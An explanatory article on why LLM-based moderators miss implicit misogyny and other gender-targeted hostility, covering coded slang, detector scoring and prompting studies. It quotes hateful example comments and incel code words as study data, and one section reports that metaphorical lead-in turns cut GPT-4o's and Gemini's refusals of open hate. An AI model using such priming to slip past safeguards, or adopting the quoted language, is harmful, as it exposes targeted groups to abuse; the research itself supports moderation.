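# Implicit gender-targeted toxicity in online comments: why it resists detection by large language models

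## What implicit hostility about gender looks like, and how detectors are scored

Gender-targeted toxicity is language that demeans, threatens or excludes people because of their gender. Most research on it concerns hostility to women, but the term also covers hostility to men and transgender people. Some of this language is explicit, such as a slur or a threat, where the words themselves are plainly hostile. The rest is implicit, so a reader has to infer hostility that the words don't literally state. Platforms and news publishers receive far too many comments for people to read, so they use software to find the hostile ones. This software is now often a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can judge a comment when given instructions in plain language. It misses implicit toxicity more often than explicit toxicity, and researchers disagree about why.

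### Hostility, rudeness and ordinary talk about gender

Many rude comments have nothing to do with gender, and most comments that mention gender are harmless. To separate these cases, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, had annotators label 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria in two steps. The annotators first decided whether a comment referred to gender at all, which excluded general insults. If it did, they decided whether it treated gender negatively, positively or neutrally. Under the guidelines, "The woman in blue is the host" is neutral, "Girls deserve equal opportunities" is positive, and "Men are trash" and "Trans women are fake" are both negative. The annotators ignored tone, so a friendly comment can still count as negative.

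In a random sample of 4,500 comments under the most popular channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the share that referred to gender ranged from 23.8% in Kenya to 35.0% in Nigeria. Among those comments, only 18% of the ones where annotators settled on a label were negative, so a detector that flagged every comment that referred to gender would be wrong about four times in five. Negative comments that referred to gender made up 2.5% of all sampled comments in India and 9.2% in Nigeria. These shares may differ in other places.

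Rudeness is different from hate speech, which targets people for a protected characteristic such as gender or religion. Perspective API, for years the standard tool for scoring online comments, defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found that some researchers had used its toxicity score to measure hate speech without mentioning the difference. The difference matters for gender because a polite sentence can still imply that women should be subordinate to men.

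Definitions of misogyny vary in the same way. The older definition is hatred of women. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader one, in which misogyny is a property of social environments where women who seem to break patriarchal norms are "kept down" by hostile or benevolent reactions. Under this definition, a comment can be misogynistic even if its writer doesn't hate women.

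### Explicit, implicit and subtle

The usual distinction between explicit and implicit abuse comes from Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*. Explicit abuse is "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive", while implicit abuse "does not immediately imply or denote abuse" and is often hidden by ambiguous terms, sarcasm or a lack of swearing. They liken this to the distinction linguists draw between denotation, a term's literal meaning, and connotation, its associations in a society. A slur has the potential to abuse even when members of the group it targets use it warmly among themselves, so a comment can be explicit in its wording without being hostile.

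Waseem and colleagues also distinguish abuse directed at a particular person from abuse about a group. They expected annotators to find the group cases harder because there is no identifiable victim. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) still uses their wording to define implicit misogyny.

Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, introduced "subtle" hate as a category separate from implicit hate. They define implicit hate as requiring the reader to go beyond the literal meaning. In subtle hate, the literal meaning is enough to convey the hate, but the sentence structure makes it hard to identify, through a conditional, a negation, unusual word order or a roundabout phrase. One of their examples is a wish for "a world in which only men could be doctors", which softens a blunt demand by phrasing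 it as a wish.

Subtlety is separate from whether a message is explicit or implicit. Ocampo and colleagues labeled every hateful message twice, as explicit or implicit and as subtle or non-subtle, and all four combinations occur. For example, a message with a slur after a long, modest preamble can be explicit and subtle, while a crude comparison with no offensive word is implicit and non-subtle.

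Of the 11,247 hateful messages that Ocampo and colleagues gathered from seven existing datasets, 1,238 (11%) were implicit and 260 (2%) were subtle. These shares don't show how common such messages are online, because they chose their sources with implicit hate in mind, and from two of the seven datasets they took only messages already labelled implicit. Labelling took about 30 seconds for an explicit message and well over a minute for an implicit or subtle one.

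### The devices

Irony is a familiar form of implicit hostility. Waseem and colleagues reprint a comment that praises someone's intelligence as "so breathtaking". It was a reply to a beauty pageant contestant who had answered a question badly, and a reader who didn't know that would see only a compliment.

Commenters can express hostility through metaphor. For example, one commenter in the Indian part of *GENDIS* wrote that a woman had "the disease of feminism", describing a political opinion as an illness to be cured.

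A common joke format in English asks for the difference between women and some object. *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights* (Muti, Emmery and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a similar kind of joke. "Woman" has no "r", so the reader has to infer the insult that women have no rights. The paper sorts implicit misogyny by 13 underlying "social dynamics", such as victim blaming.

With presupposition, the writer takes something for granted instead of asserting it. Waseem and colleagues give an example from earlier research in which a man called Brendan is asked, "What beauty salon did you visit?" The question would be ordinary in other contexts, but here it presupposes the visit and mocks him for it. The mockery works only if readers assume grooming is for women, and the insult also depends on a low view of femininity, even though its target is a man.

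A negative stereotype can include praise, as in "Women are strong, but emotional", which the *GENDIS* guidelines class as negative. Benevolent sexism consists entirely of praise or protectiveness. The term comes from the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske, who distinguished it from hostile sexism in 1996. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) gives the example "Women should be cherished and protected by men." *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) describes both hostile and benevolent forms of paternalism. The hostile form holds that women require male authority, and the benevolent form holds that men should care for and shield them. Both put men in charge, but a detector that relies on negative sentiment will miss the benevolent form because it contains none.

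Readers may not understand a comment that uses a neologism, which can be a new word or an old word with a new meaning. A mild example is "simp", a term for a man whom the speaker considers too eager to please women. Someone who doesn't know the term won't understand the comment "typical simp". Old words with new meanings are harder to recognize because readers may assume the familiar meaning. Waseem and colleagues mention forums whose members used "skype", the name of a video-calling service, as a code word for a slur against Jews.

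Finally, a comment may allude to a person or event. In 2023 an Italian student, Giulia Cecchettin, was murdered by her former boyfriend, and her sister Elena spoke publicly about the culture she held responsible. Under a headline proposing Elena as woman of the year, a commenter wrote that the dignified thing is silence. Crescenzi and colleagues read this as a claim that women who speak publicly about their suffering lack dignity. Without the headline and the history, the comment is a remark about grief.

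These devices overlap. Ocampo and colleagues had a linguist label their implicit messages for 18 properties, and most messages had several. Inference was the most common (59%), followed by dependence on missing context (49%). Irony appeared in 22% and metaphor in 8%. The exact percentages deserve little weight because only one person did the labelling and the messages concern many groups besides women. Still, the ranking suggests that detecting implicit hostility depends less on recognising figures of speech than on working out what the writer left unsaid.

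Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues offer a way to write out that unsaid part. They treat an implicit comment as an argument with a step missing, and they borrow the name for the step, the warrant, from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Consider "Be a real man and stop crying", another comment that the *GENDIS* guidelines class as negative:

- Literal content: the writer tells someone to be a real man and to stop crying.
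- Missing premise: real men do not cry.
- Implied claim: the person falls short as a man because he is crying.

The comment uses only ordinary words, and its hostility about gender comes from a premise the writer never states. That premise also determines the kind of hostility. A jibe that one woman knows nothing about sport could be a personal attack, but it is misogyny if it rests on the generalisation that women do not understand sport.

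### Three kinds of detector

A toxicity classifier is a smaller model trained only to score text for toxicity. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered free since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It scores each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for related attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack, and its users choose the score above which a comment counts as toxic.

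Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's score corresponds neither to the severity of a comment nor to the share of people who would object to it. They also list implicit hate among the things the tool systematically misses. Perspective scores each text in isolation, so the same words get the same score in every conversation. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day, but it will remain the baseline in many published comparisons.

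The main alternative is a general-purpose LLM with a definition in its prompt. Koch and colleagues, for instance, gave four LLMs the definitions of their labels and a fixed answer format but no labelled examples, a set-up known as zero-shot. An operator can change the rule in a minute by rewriting the definition, whereas a classifier would need new training data. The LLM can also generate reasons for its decision, but those reasons may not be what produced it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested LLMs on slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, and found that adding explicit definitions changed the justifications more than the decisions.

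Safety filters are LLMs that a developer has trained further for moderation, a step called fine-tuning. Several exist mainly to screen conversations between people and chatbots, and a comment section is not quite the setting they were made for. Their outputs differ:

| Filter | Developer | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Safe or unsafe, with one of 14 hazard categories |
| ShieldGemma | Google | The probability that a text violates a policy written in the prompt |
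| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Yes or no on harmful request, harmful response and refusal |
| Omni-Moderation | OpenAI | A score for each category, including hate and harassment |

Most other filters also choose between two verdicts, although *TWGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard has a middle level, "Controversial". Filters are also becoming harder to distinguish from prompted LLMs. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents filters that read a developer's own written policy each time they run.

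All this makes comparisons difficult. Chance and Chang had to convert each output to their own labels. For example, they counted an "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. Under such a rule, a filter can be scored as correct even if it flagged the comment for something other than the slur, such as sexual content.

### How researchers score a detector

Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are hostile, a rate within the range that Koch and colleagues found. A detector flags 70 comments, of which 30 are hostile and 40 are not.

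| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not hostile | 40 | 910 | 950 |

Recall is the share of hostile comments that the detector catches, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hostile, here 30 of 70, or 43%. A lower cut-off catches more hostile comments but usually flags more harmless ones too, so raising recall tends to reduce precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.50 in this example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a detector needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

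Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. A detector that flags nothing would score higher, at 95%, because it would be right about all 950 harmless comments.

Macro-F1 guards against this by computing F1 for each class separately and taking the plain average. The detector's F1 on the harmless class is 0.97, so its macro-F1 is about 0.73, while the detector that flags nothing gets 0.49. The average can still hide poor performance on a class. When Koch and colleagues asked the LLM Llama-3.1-8B to classify gender-related comments as negative, neutral or positive, its macro-F1 was 0.41, but its F1 scores for those classes were 0.70, 0.28 and 0.24 respectively.

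The mix of comments in the test matters as much as the choice of metric. Researchers compare detectors on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled examples, and they often make half of the examples hostile. *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a balanced benchmark of this kind for French forum comments, although under 5% of its full collection was toxic. Suppose the detector in the worked case faced 500 hostile and 500 harmless comments, with its error rates on each unchanged. Recall would still be 60%, but the detector would wrongly flag only about 21 comments. Precision would rise from 43% to 93% and F1 from 0.50 to 0.73. A score from a balanced benchmark therefore reveals little about how many people a moderator would wrongly accuse by relying on the detector.

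Some collections contain only hostile comments, such as ImplicIT-Mis, a set of 1,120 Italian Facebook comments that Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues compiled. These collections have no harmless comments to flag by mistake, so recall is the only meaningful score, and a detector that flags everything gets 100%. Higher recall on such a set may mean that a detector is better at recognizing hostility, or just that it flags comments more readily.

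A single score for all hostile comments can also hide poor performance on the implicit ones, which are usually the minority. Ocampo and colleagues asked models to sort messages into harmless, explicit and implicit. One of the best on implicit hate was a version of HateBERT, a smaller language model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The researchers had given this version extra training examples of implicit hate, and it scored an F1 of 0.83 on explicit hate and 0.53 on implicit hate. Part of the gap comes from the three-way task, in which labeling an implicit message explicit counts as an error, even though a moderator would be satisfied with that result. When they scored each type of hate against harmless messages alone, the figures were 0.85 and 0.67, a smaller but still large gap.

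All of these scores depend on the labels being right. Researchers check this by having several people label the same comments and measuring annotator agreement, the extent to which they agree beyond chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of the 1,000 comments as hostile, with 30 in common. They agree on 96% of the comments, but two people who each marked 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance, 5.5 points, by the maximum possible, 9.5 points, which gives 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and can also be calculated with more than two annotators or with missing labels. For the judgement of negative, positive or neutral, Koch and colleagues report an alpha of 0.83 in India and 0.49 in Nigeria.

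Disagreement between annotators limits what a detector's score can mean. In *TOXIFRENCH*, two annotators gave the same label to 90% of a sample, and Delaval and colleagues treat that figure as a rough ceiling for any detector tested on the data. A detector that matches the labels 95% of the time has probably learned one annotator's habits.

### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed five reasons why LLMs struggle with implicit toxicity about gender, and more than one can apply to the same comment.

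1. An LLM may take the words at face value, or connect them to a familiar stereotype, without working out what this particular comment implies.
2. It may lack the knowledge that the inference needs, such as the current sense of a slang word or the news story behind an allusion.
3. It usually receives the comment alone, without the headline and the replies that give it its meaning.
4. People disagree about which comments are hostile, so some of what counts as a detector's error is a dispute over the label.
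5. Older benchmarks contain so much open abuse that a detector could score well on them while missing most of the implicit kind.

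## The view that models miss what a comment implies

To recognise the hostility in an implicit comment, a reader has to supply a premise that the writer left out. On this view, LLMs often don't supply it. They detect that a comment is about women, blame or feminism, and generate whatever usually accompanies those words in their training data.

On this view, an LLM can get many comments right without working out what they imply. Stereotypes about women are so common in training text that an LLM can produce a plausible one for almost any comment that mentions women. This guess looks like understanding when the comment relies on that stereotype, but it fails when the writer is being ironic or relies on a less familiar premise. In one English post, a man complains that his wife gets angry about her pet names, then reveals that he calls her "sandwich making machine". When Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues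 asked an LLM what the post assumed, it answered that the post described a personal interaction and did not generalise about women. That answer fits the literal wording but misses that the joke reduces a wife to kitchen labour.

If this view is right, LLMs should often state a comment's implied premise incorrectly even when they classify the comment correctly, and prompts that guide them through the inference should improve detection. Researchers have tested both predictions.

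### Two collections of implicit misogyny

Much of the evidence comes from two collections that Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues assembled in 2024. The Italian one, ImplicIT-Mis, contains 1,120 Facebook comments that one of the researchers, who had been a target of misogyny, gathered by hand between November 2023 and January 2024. About 70% reply to articles from two national newspapers, and the collection includes the headline or post that each comment answers. None of its 20 most characteristic words is a slur. For 150 of the comments, annotators wrote out the unstated premise.

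The English collection, SBIC+, has 2,409 posts. All but 65 come from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, an older set of posts from sites such as Reddit, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Each post has a human-written statement of the stereotype behind it, but no headline or thread. The researchers filtered out posts with explicit slurs, but some slurs remain, along with sexually explicit jokes and many riddles about the difference between women and some object. Crescenzi and colleagues, who use a version with 2,344 posts, describe it as less implicit than the Italian collection.

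Language is therefore only one possible reason for an LLM to do better on one collection than on the other. Neither ImplicIT-Mis nor SBIC+ contains harmless texts, so researchers cannot use either to test for false alarms.

### Asking for the missing premise

Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues tested two small LLMs, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 8 billion and 7 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Each LLM had to decide whether a comment was misogynistic. Depending on the prompt, it gave only a verdict, first wrote out the implied assumption, or first wrote out the claim and its unstated warrant. The table gives the recall of Llama-3-8B, the better of the two in most settings, when the prompt included a few labelled examples.

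| Prompt | ImplicIT-Mis | SBIC+ |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.738 | 0.719 |
| Implied assumption, then verdict | 0.480 | 0.616 |
| Claim and warrant, then verdict | 0.725 | 0.594 |

Writing out the reasoning never improved Llama's recall here, but the figures for the implied assumption are hard to interpret. Although told to write the assumption first, Llama usually gave only a verdict. It wrote an assumption for just 87 Italian comments and 71 English posts. In English it also refused many requests because of its safety training, and the researchers counted each refusal as a miss. Had they counted refusals as correct, the recall of 0.616 would have been 0.913. Reasoning did help Mistral, whose recall on the Italian comments rose from 0.259 when it gave only a verdict to 0.556 with the warrant prompt.

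The premises are more informative than the verdicts. The researchers read 150 of them in each language: Llama's warrants for the Italian comments and Mistral's assumptions for the English posts. About two-thirds of the Italian ones and half of the English ones were wrong, for these reasons:

| Error | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference with no clearer cause | 42 | 34 |
| Unfamiliar person | 17 | 0 |
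| Metaphor or other figure of speech | 14 | 1 |
| Assumption that supports the comment | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong translation | 10 | – |
| Right premise, but a verdict of "not misogynistic" | 3 | 4 |
| Irony or sarcasm | 2 | 26 |

The counts only partly support the view. Missed irony and metaphor are failures of inference. For example, one Italian commenter wrote that if you put a stuffed animal between "them", they would fight over it, and Llama's interpretation was that men argue easily. But unfamiliar people and mistranslations account for 27 of the 100 Italian errors, and better reasoning cannot make up for missing information about who a comment refers to. The largest group consists of errors that fit no other category. Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues attribute these to stereotypes and chance correlations that the LLMs absorbed in training. This is plausible, but they infer it from the LLMs' answers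 without examining how the LLMs produced them.

Some of the errors are also debatable. For the comment "good girls don't get raped", the LLM's assumption was that women control whether they get raped. The researchers count this as an error because the assumption supports the comment. Yet it is close to the premise the commenter relies on, and the answer only fails to indicate that this premise is false.

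By the researchers' count, 37% of the correct verdicts in the English sample rested on wrong premises. They put the Italian figure at 100%, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that about a third of the Italian warrants were right and nearly all of those led to the right verdict.

Reasoning sometimes made detection worse. The researchers examined 50 texts in each language that Llama had flagged when it gave only a verdict but missed when it had to reason. When reasoning, Llama tended to treat a remark about a woman as a remark about people in general. One commenter called a woman an anorexic liar, and Llama decided this was not misogynistic because anorexia affects both men and women. The feminine ending of the Italian adjective in the text itself showed that the target was a woman.

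Automatic scores would have hidden much of this. BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, gave Mistral's English assumptions 0.82 out of 1 for similarity to the human-written ones, although half of those the researchers read were wrong. The same caution applies to the scores in *HateMirage* (2026), in which LLMs had to state the target, intent and implication of subtly abusive comments. Without examples, all seven small LLMs scored 5 to 14 points out of 100 lower on implication than on intent for similarity to the human answer. That fits the view that models miss what a comment implies, but people may also phrase implications in more varied ways. The LLMs also sometimes named the most prominent or first noun as the target, which is more direct evidence for the view.

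### Thirteen social dynamics

An LLM that understands an implicit comment should also be able to tell what kind of hostility it expresses. Muti, Emmery and colleagues tested this with their 13 social dynamics, which they derived from feminist research and patterns in the comments. Three linguists per language labelled 500 of the English posts and 400 of the Italian comments, assigning an average of two dynamics to each text. The LLMs then chose from the same list, at first without examples. The table shows the F1 score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, on each dynamic.

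| Social dynamic | What it covers | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belittling of emotions | Treating women's feelings or experiences as trivial | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Male-dominated power | Men's control over women's decisions | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Conservative limits | Criticism of women who depart from traditional roles | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Beauty standards | Expectations about how women should look | 0.00 | 0.50 |
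| Mocking | Ridicule through jokes, sarcasm or irony | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Stereotyping | Unfounded generalisations about women | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Whataboutism | Diverting attention from women's problems, often to men's | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Double standards | Judging the same behaviour differently by gender | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Victim blaming | Holding a victim responsible for an attack | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Aggression | Threats and other violent hostility | 0.49 | 0.19 |
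| Dismissal of feminism | Denying inequality or attacking feminists | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Sexual objectification | Reducing a woman to her body | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Gender distinction | Insisting that biological sex fixes two genders | 0.00 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest macro-F1 of the nine LLMs, with 0.134 in English and 0.216 in Italian, compared with 0.077 and 0.072 for random guessing. Minerva, an LLM trained from scratch on Italian text, came second in Italian with 0.197, and no other LLM exceeded 0.091 in English. Including the annotators' complete guidelines in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 0.164 in English and 0.176 in Italian but lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 0.115 and 0.116.

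Some wrong labels share a word root with the comment. The Italian sentence "non è colpa loro se sono stupide" means that you can't blame them for being stupid. It was labeled victim blaming, "colpevolizzazione della vittima", most likely because "colpa" means blame. The sentence insults women's intelligence and has no victim in it. In English, the phrase "the next girl to reject me" led to the label for rejection of feminism. GPT-4o-mini also used the victim blaming label far too often. It found 83% of the English posts that belonged in that category, but its precision was 0.04, so about 24 of every 25 posts it put there did not belong.

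It is less clear how much of the failure such associations explain. Muti, Emmery and colleagues counted the words shared by each text and the label GPT-4o-mini chose for it. They found 45 in the 500 English posts and 10 in the 400 Italian comments, or 54 and 23 when they compared word stems. Direct overlap can therefore account for only a small part of the errors, though this count excludes looser associations. Overlap is also not always a mistake, since a post that mentions feminism may well be dismissing it.

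The test is also much harder than deciding whether a comment is hostile. A joke can mock, stereotype and objectify at once, and the annotators often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.46 in English and 0.34 in Italian. Because the researchers kept every label any annotator chose, an LLM could lose marks for omitting a dynamic that two of the three annotators had also omitted.

The zeros in the English column may be unreliable. Four other LLMs (Llama 2, Tower and two versions of Mistral) scored above zero on exactly four English dynamics: aggression, sexual objectification, victim blaming and whataboutism. Those are the only four whose names are identical in the prompt and the published results. "Mockery" in the prompt, for example, became "mocking" in the results. The pattern may instead arise because aggression and objectification are easier to recognise than most dynamics, and the researchers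 did try to match altered names to the right category. But if some correct answers went unmatched, the English scores are too low.

A smaller comparison produced more favourable results. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to explain what a text implied before choosing the dynamics, then judged 100 answers in each language by hand.

| | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Category and explanation both right | 57 | 46 |
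| Only the category right | 7 | 15 |
| Only the explanation right | 19 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 17 | 23 |

GPT-4o-mini explained 76 of the English posts correctly, far more than one would expect from a macro-F1 of 0.134. Part of the difference comes from lenient grading, since an explanation needed only one right dynamic to count as correct, and many explanations were very general. Most of the English posts with both parts right were also explicit ones that the filter had missed. An exception was a riddle that asks what the "e" in "woman" stands for and answers "equal". GPT-4o-mini correctly explained the point of the joke, that the word does not contain equality.

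The seven English posts for which GPT-4o-mini got only the category right fit the view best. In one, the writer says hi to a feminist and then announces a court date, a joke that assumes feminists accuse men over nothing. The model chose a suitable category, probably because of the word "feminist", but did not identify the assumption. The 19 posts for which it got only the explanation right count against the view, because it stated the implication but chose the wrong label. For seven of those 19, the researchers considered its label defensible too.

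### Metaphors with a friendly surface

Metaphor is a hard test of inference because a hateful metaphor can be made entirely of pleasant words. Tests in 2025 used 150 examples each of explicit, implicit and metaphorical hate. Five general LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, each recognised more than 71% of the explicit examples. The best of the five on metaphorical hate, Gemini 1.5 Pro, recognised only 54.6% of the examples. Safety filters showed a similar decline. Small model size cannot fully explain these results, because several of the LLMs were leading models at the time.

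Friendly metaphors can also make an LLM less likely to object to open hate that follows them. GPT-4o refused or gave a warning 95% of the time when an openly hateful sentence began a conversation, but only 43% of the time when it came after three metaphorical turns. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 78%. An LLM that neither refused nor gave a warning may still have recognised the hate. The examples targeted characteristics such as race and religion and did not come from real comment sections, so the exact figures may not apply to comments about gender.

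### Prompts that spell out the inference

If LLMs fail because they skip the inference, a prompt that takes them through it should help. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference Chain (PIC) Improving LLMs' Reasoning of Authentic Implicit Toxic Language*, based such a prompt on relevance theory, a linguistic account of how listeners work out what a speaker means. They tested it on 3,097 pairs of a post and a comment from the Chinese platforms Weibo and RedNote. They found the posts with keywords related to gender and removed openly toxic comments. They also kept only pairs on which both annotators agreed. Of these comments, 2,148 were harmless, 682 were toxic towards women, 193 were toxic towards men and 74 were "anti-toxic". The prompt has five steps:

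1. Explain in everyday language any metaphors and any words with a special meaning, such as "sissy" and "delicate wife".
2. Explain the literal meaning of the comment.
3. Find anything in that meaning that conflicts with gender equality, or answer "none".
4. Decide whether the comment discriminates by gender.
5. Choose one of the four categories.

One comment replaced the Chinese character for "man" with one that sounds the same but means a cut of meat, and described it as "born solely to entertain me". With the five steps, GPT-4o identified the pun and the implication that men exist for other people's amusement. With a general instruction to think step by step, it produced vague remarks about sarcasm and did not detect the toxicity.

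The table shows how often each LLM chose the right category.

| LLM | Direct question | Five steps | Five steps and safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.0% | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 45.0% | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.2% | 74.4% | 78.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.4% |

The five steps raised accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points for every LLM except QwQ-32B, the only one built specifically for reasoning. Longer answers alone do not explain the gains, because the general instruction to think step by step lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama and helped the two DeepSeek models less than the five steps did.

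Even with these gains, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did better than an LLM that called every comment harmless, which would be right 69% of the time. The LLMs had also been mistaking harmless comments for hostile ones, which is a different error from the one the view predicts. When asked directly, DeepSeek-V2.5 was wrong about 55% of all comments. Only 31% were anything other than harmless, so at least 24% of all comments must have been harmless ones that it misclassified. The five steps may therefore have helped partly by removing false alarms rather than by finding hidden hostility.

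Besides giving a method of inference, the prompt also mentions two slang terms and tells the LLM to judge comments by whether they conflict with gender equality. A list of safety rules with no inference steps produced about half the average improvement, so some of the benefit probably comes from telling the LLM what counts as toxic.

Some steps of human inference also do not help an LLM. Chen and Wang began with six steps from relevance theory but dropped the first two because they lowered accuracy. Even with the final prompts, all five LLMs failed on about 7.5% of the pairs. Many of the comments in those pairs involved a change of perspective, such as a man writing as if he were a woman to mock women.

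Other prompts have helped in similar ways. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) gave LLMs instructions based on theories of implied meaning, and the gains were clearest on irony. Gains on metaphor appeared mainly in LLMs with at least 14 billion parameters, about twice the size of most of those that failed to identify the social dynamics. *Cracking the Code* (2025) improved detection of implicit hate in Chinese and English by describing six ways writers encode it. But one procedure may not suit every comment. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) criticises methods that treat all implicit hate alike, and separates it into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds.

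### Flagging a comment without understanding it

A moderator mainly needs to know whether a comment is hostile, so an LLM that gives poor explanations could still be useful. Crescenzi and colleagues found a large gap between detecting hostility and explaining it. Given only the text, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of SBIC+. On ImplicIT-Mis, it flagged 77% with an English prompt and 84% with an Italian one. Two of the researchers then rated its explanations for 100 texts in each language from 0 to 2, with 2 meaning it had identified the implied assumption. The average was 1.35 for English and 0.59 for Italian, even though the Italian prompt for explanations included the headline.

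A model can still miss what a comment implies when it is given the meaning of the slang. One post mocks a "roastie" for thinking that women can be "fa", short for "forever alone". "Roastie" is a derogatory term for women among incels, men who say they cannot find a partner. The joke depends on the incel belief that any woman can find a partner. After the researchers added a definition of "roastie" to the prompt, Llama still explained the post as a comment on promiscuity.

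The high recall figures are weak evidence of understanding. The basic English prompt contained three worked examples, all with the answer "yes", which was also the right answer for every text in the collection.

Fluent explanations can be misleading too. *HateXScore* (2026), which presents a set of measures for the quality of such explanations, found that almost all LLMs stated a clear verdict on explicit hate, but only some gave reasons that supported it. On implicit hate, the quality of the reasons varied more between LLMs.

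Almost all of the evidence about premises and social dynamics comes from GPT-4o-mini and LLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are all far weaker than the best LLMs now available. It shows that small LLMs often miss what a comment implies, but not that all LLMs do. More capable LLMs may also make the opposite error and flag harmless comments. In *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian benchmark, implicit hate made up 7% of the hateful texts, but about 31% of those that a fine-tuned Llama 3 missed and 22% of those that GPT-5 missed. However, GPT-5 also flagged harmless metaphors as hate. Such over-flagging would look like better understanding on ImplicIT-Mis.

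## The view that models do not know the words, people and events

An LLM can reason well and still misread a comment because it does not know one of the words, or the person or event behind it. A user on one incel forum wrote that a film "is about normies roping and mentalcels going ER". Among incels, "roping" means suicide, and "going ER" means committing a mass murder aimed at women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.3, when asked to translate the post, answered that average people form romantic relationships while isolated intellectuals feel distress or rage. More careful reasoning would not have helped, because the sentence does not explain who ER was.

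This explanation predicts that LLMs will do worst on terms they cannot define, and that supplying the meaning will remove most of the errors.

### How an ordinary word becomes a gendered insult

Some insults are new words, but many are familiar words that gain a hostile meaning and keep their harmless one. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) call this "polysemy retention" in *HALTT*. "Ratchet", for example, still means a mechanical device, but it is also a misogynistic slur. A list of banned words works badly for such terms because it would also flag their harmless uses.

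In Chinese, "country girl" literally describes a woman living an idealised rural life. Commenters now use it to mock feminists, whom they accuse of wanting privileges for women without obligations. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label began as teasing in online communities and became a hostile way to shut down feminist opinions. An LLM that has learned only the literal sense will misinterpret the insult as a remark about the countryside.

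"Little fairy" began as a compliment to beautiful women, but people now often use it ironically to disparage them. One Chinese commenter wrote, "She is a noble little fairy and cannot be messed with." A reader might detect the sarcasm here without knowing the term's history, but a shorter comment may contain no other clues.

The incel term "roastie" comes from a crude comparison between women's genitals and roast beef. In Britain, the same word is an everyday name for roast potatoes. Comments that use the insult no longer include the comparison, so readers need to know the definition.

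*Cracking the Code* sorts such expressions into six types. The researchers started with 43 categories from studies of Chinese rhetoric and internet slang and narrowed them to ten. Annotators then applied these to 200 comments from ToxiCN, a collection from the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Tieba, and the researchers kept the six most frequent.

| Type | How it hides the meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
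| Abbreviation | Shortens a word or phrase | "txl" for *tóngxìngliàn*, homosexuality |
| Metaphor | Compares the target to something unrelated | "Big fat pig" for an overweight woman |
| Irony | Says the opposite of what the writer means | "Little fairy" |
| Pun | Replaces a word with one that sounds similar | Two harmless characters pronounced almost like "bitch" |
| Idiom | Borrows a colloquial or dialect phrase | A Hong Kong term for gay men |
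| Argot | Uses the private language of a group | "Getting greened" for being cheated on |

None of these types is hateful in itself. An LLM may be able to work out a new metaphor or an ironic compliment, but it usually has to know an abbreviation or a piece of argot already. This may be why describing the six types in a prompt did little to improve detection in Chinese comments, since telling an LLM that commenters use puns does not explain what a particular pun means. Llama2-Chinese-13B scored an F1 of 0.66 on ToxiCN without the descriptions, and no combination of names, explanations and examples raised that score. The Chinese gains came mainly from a different method, training a small classifier on the LLM's internal representations.

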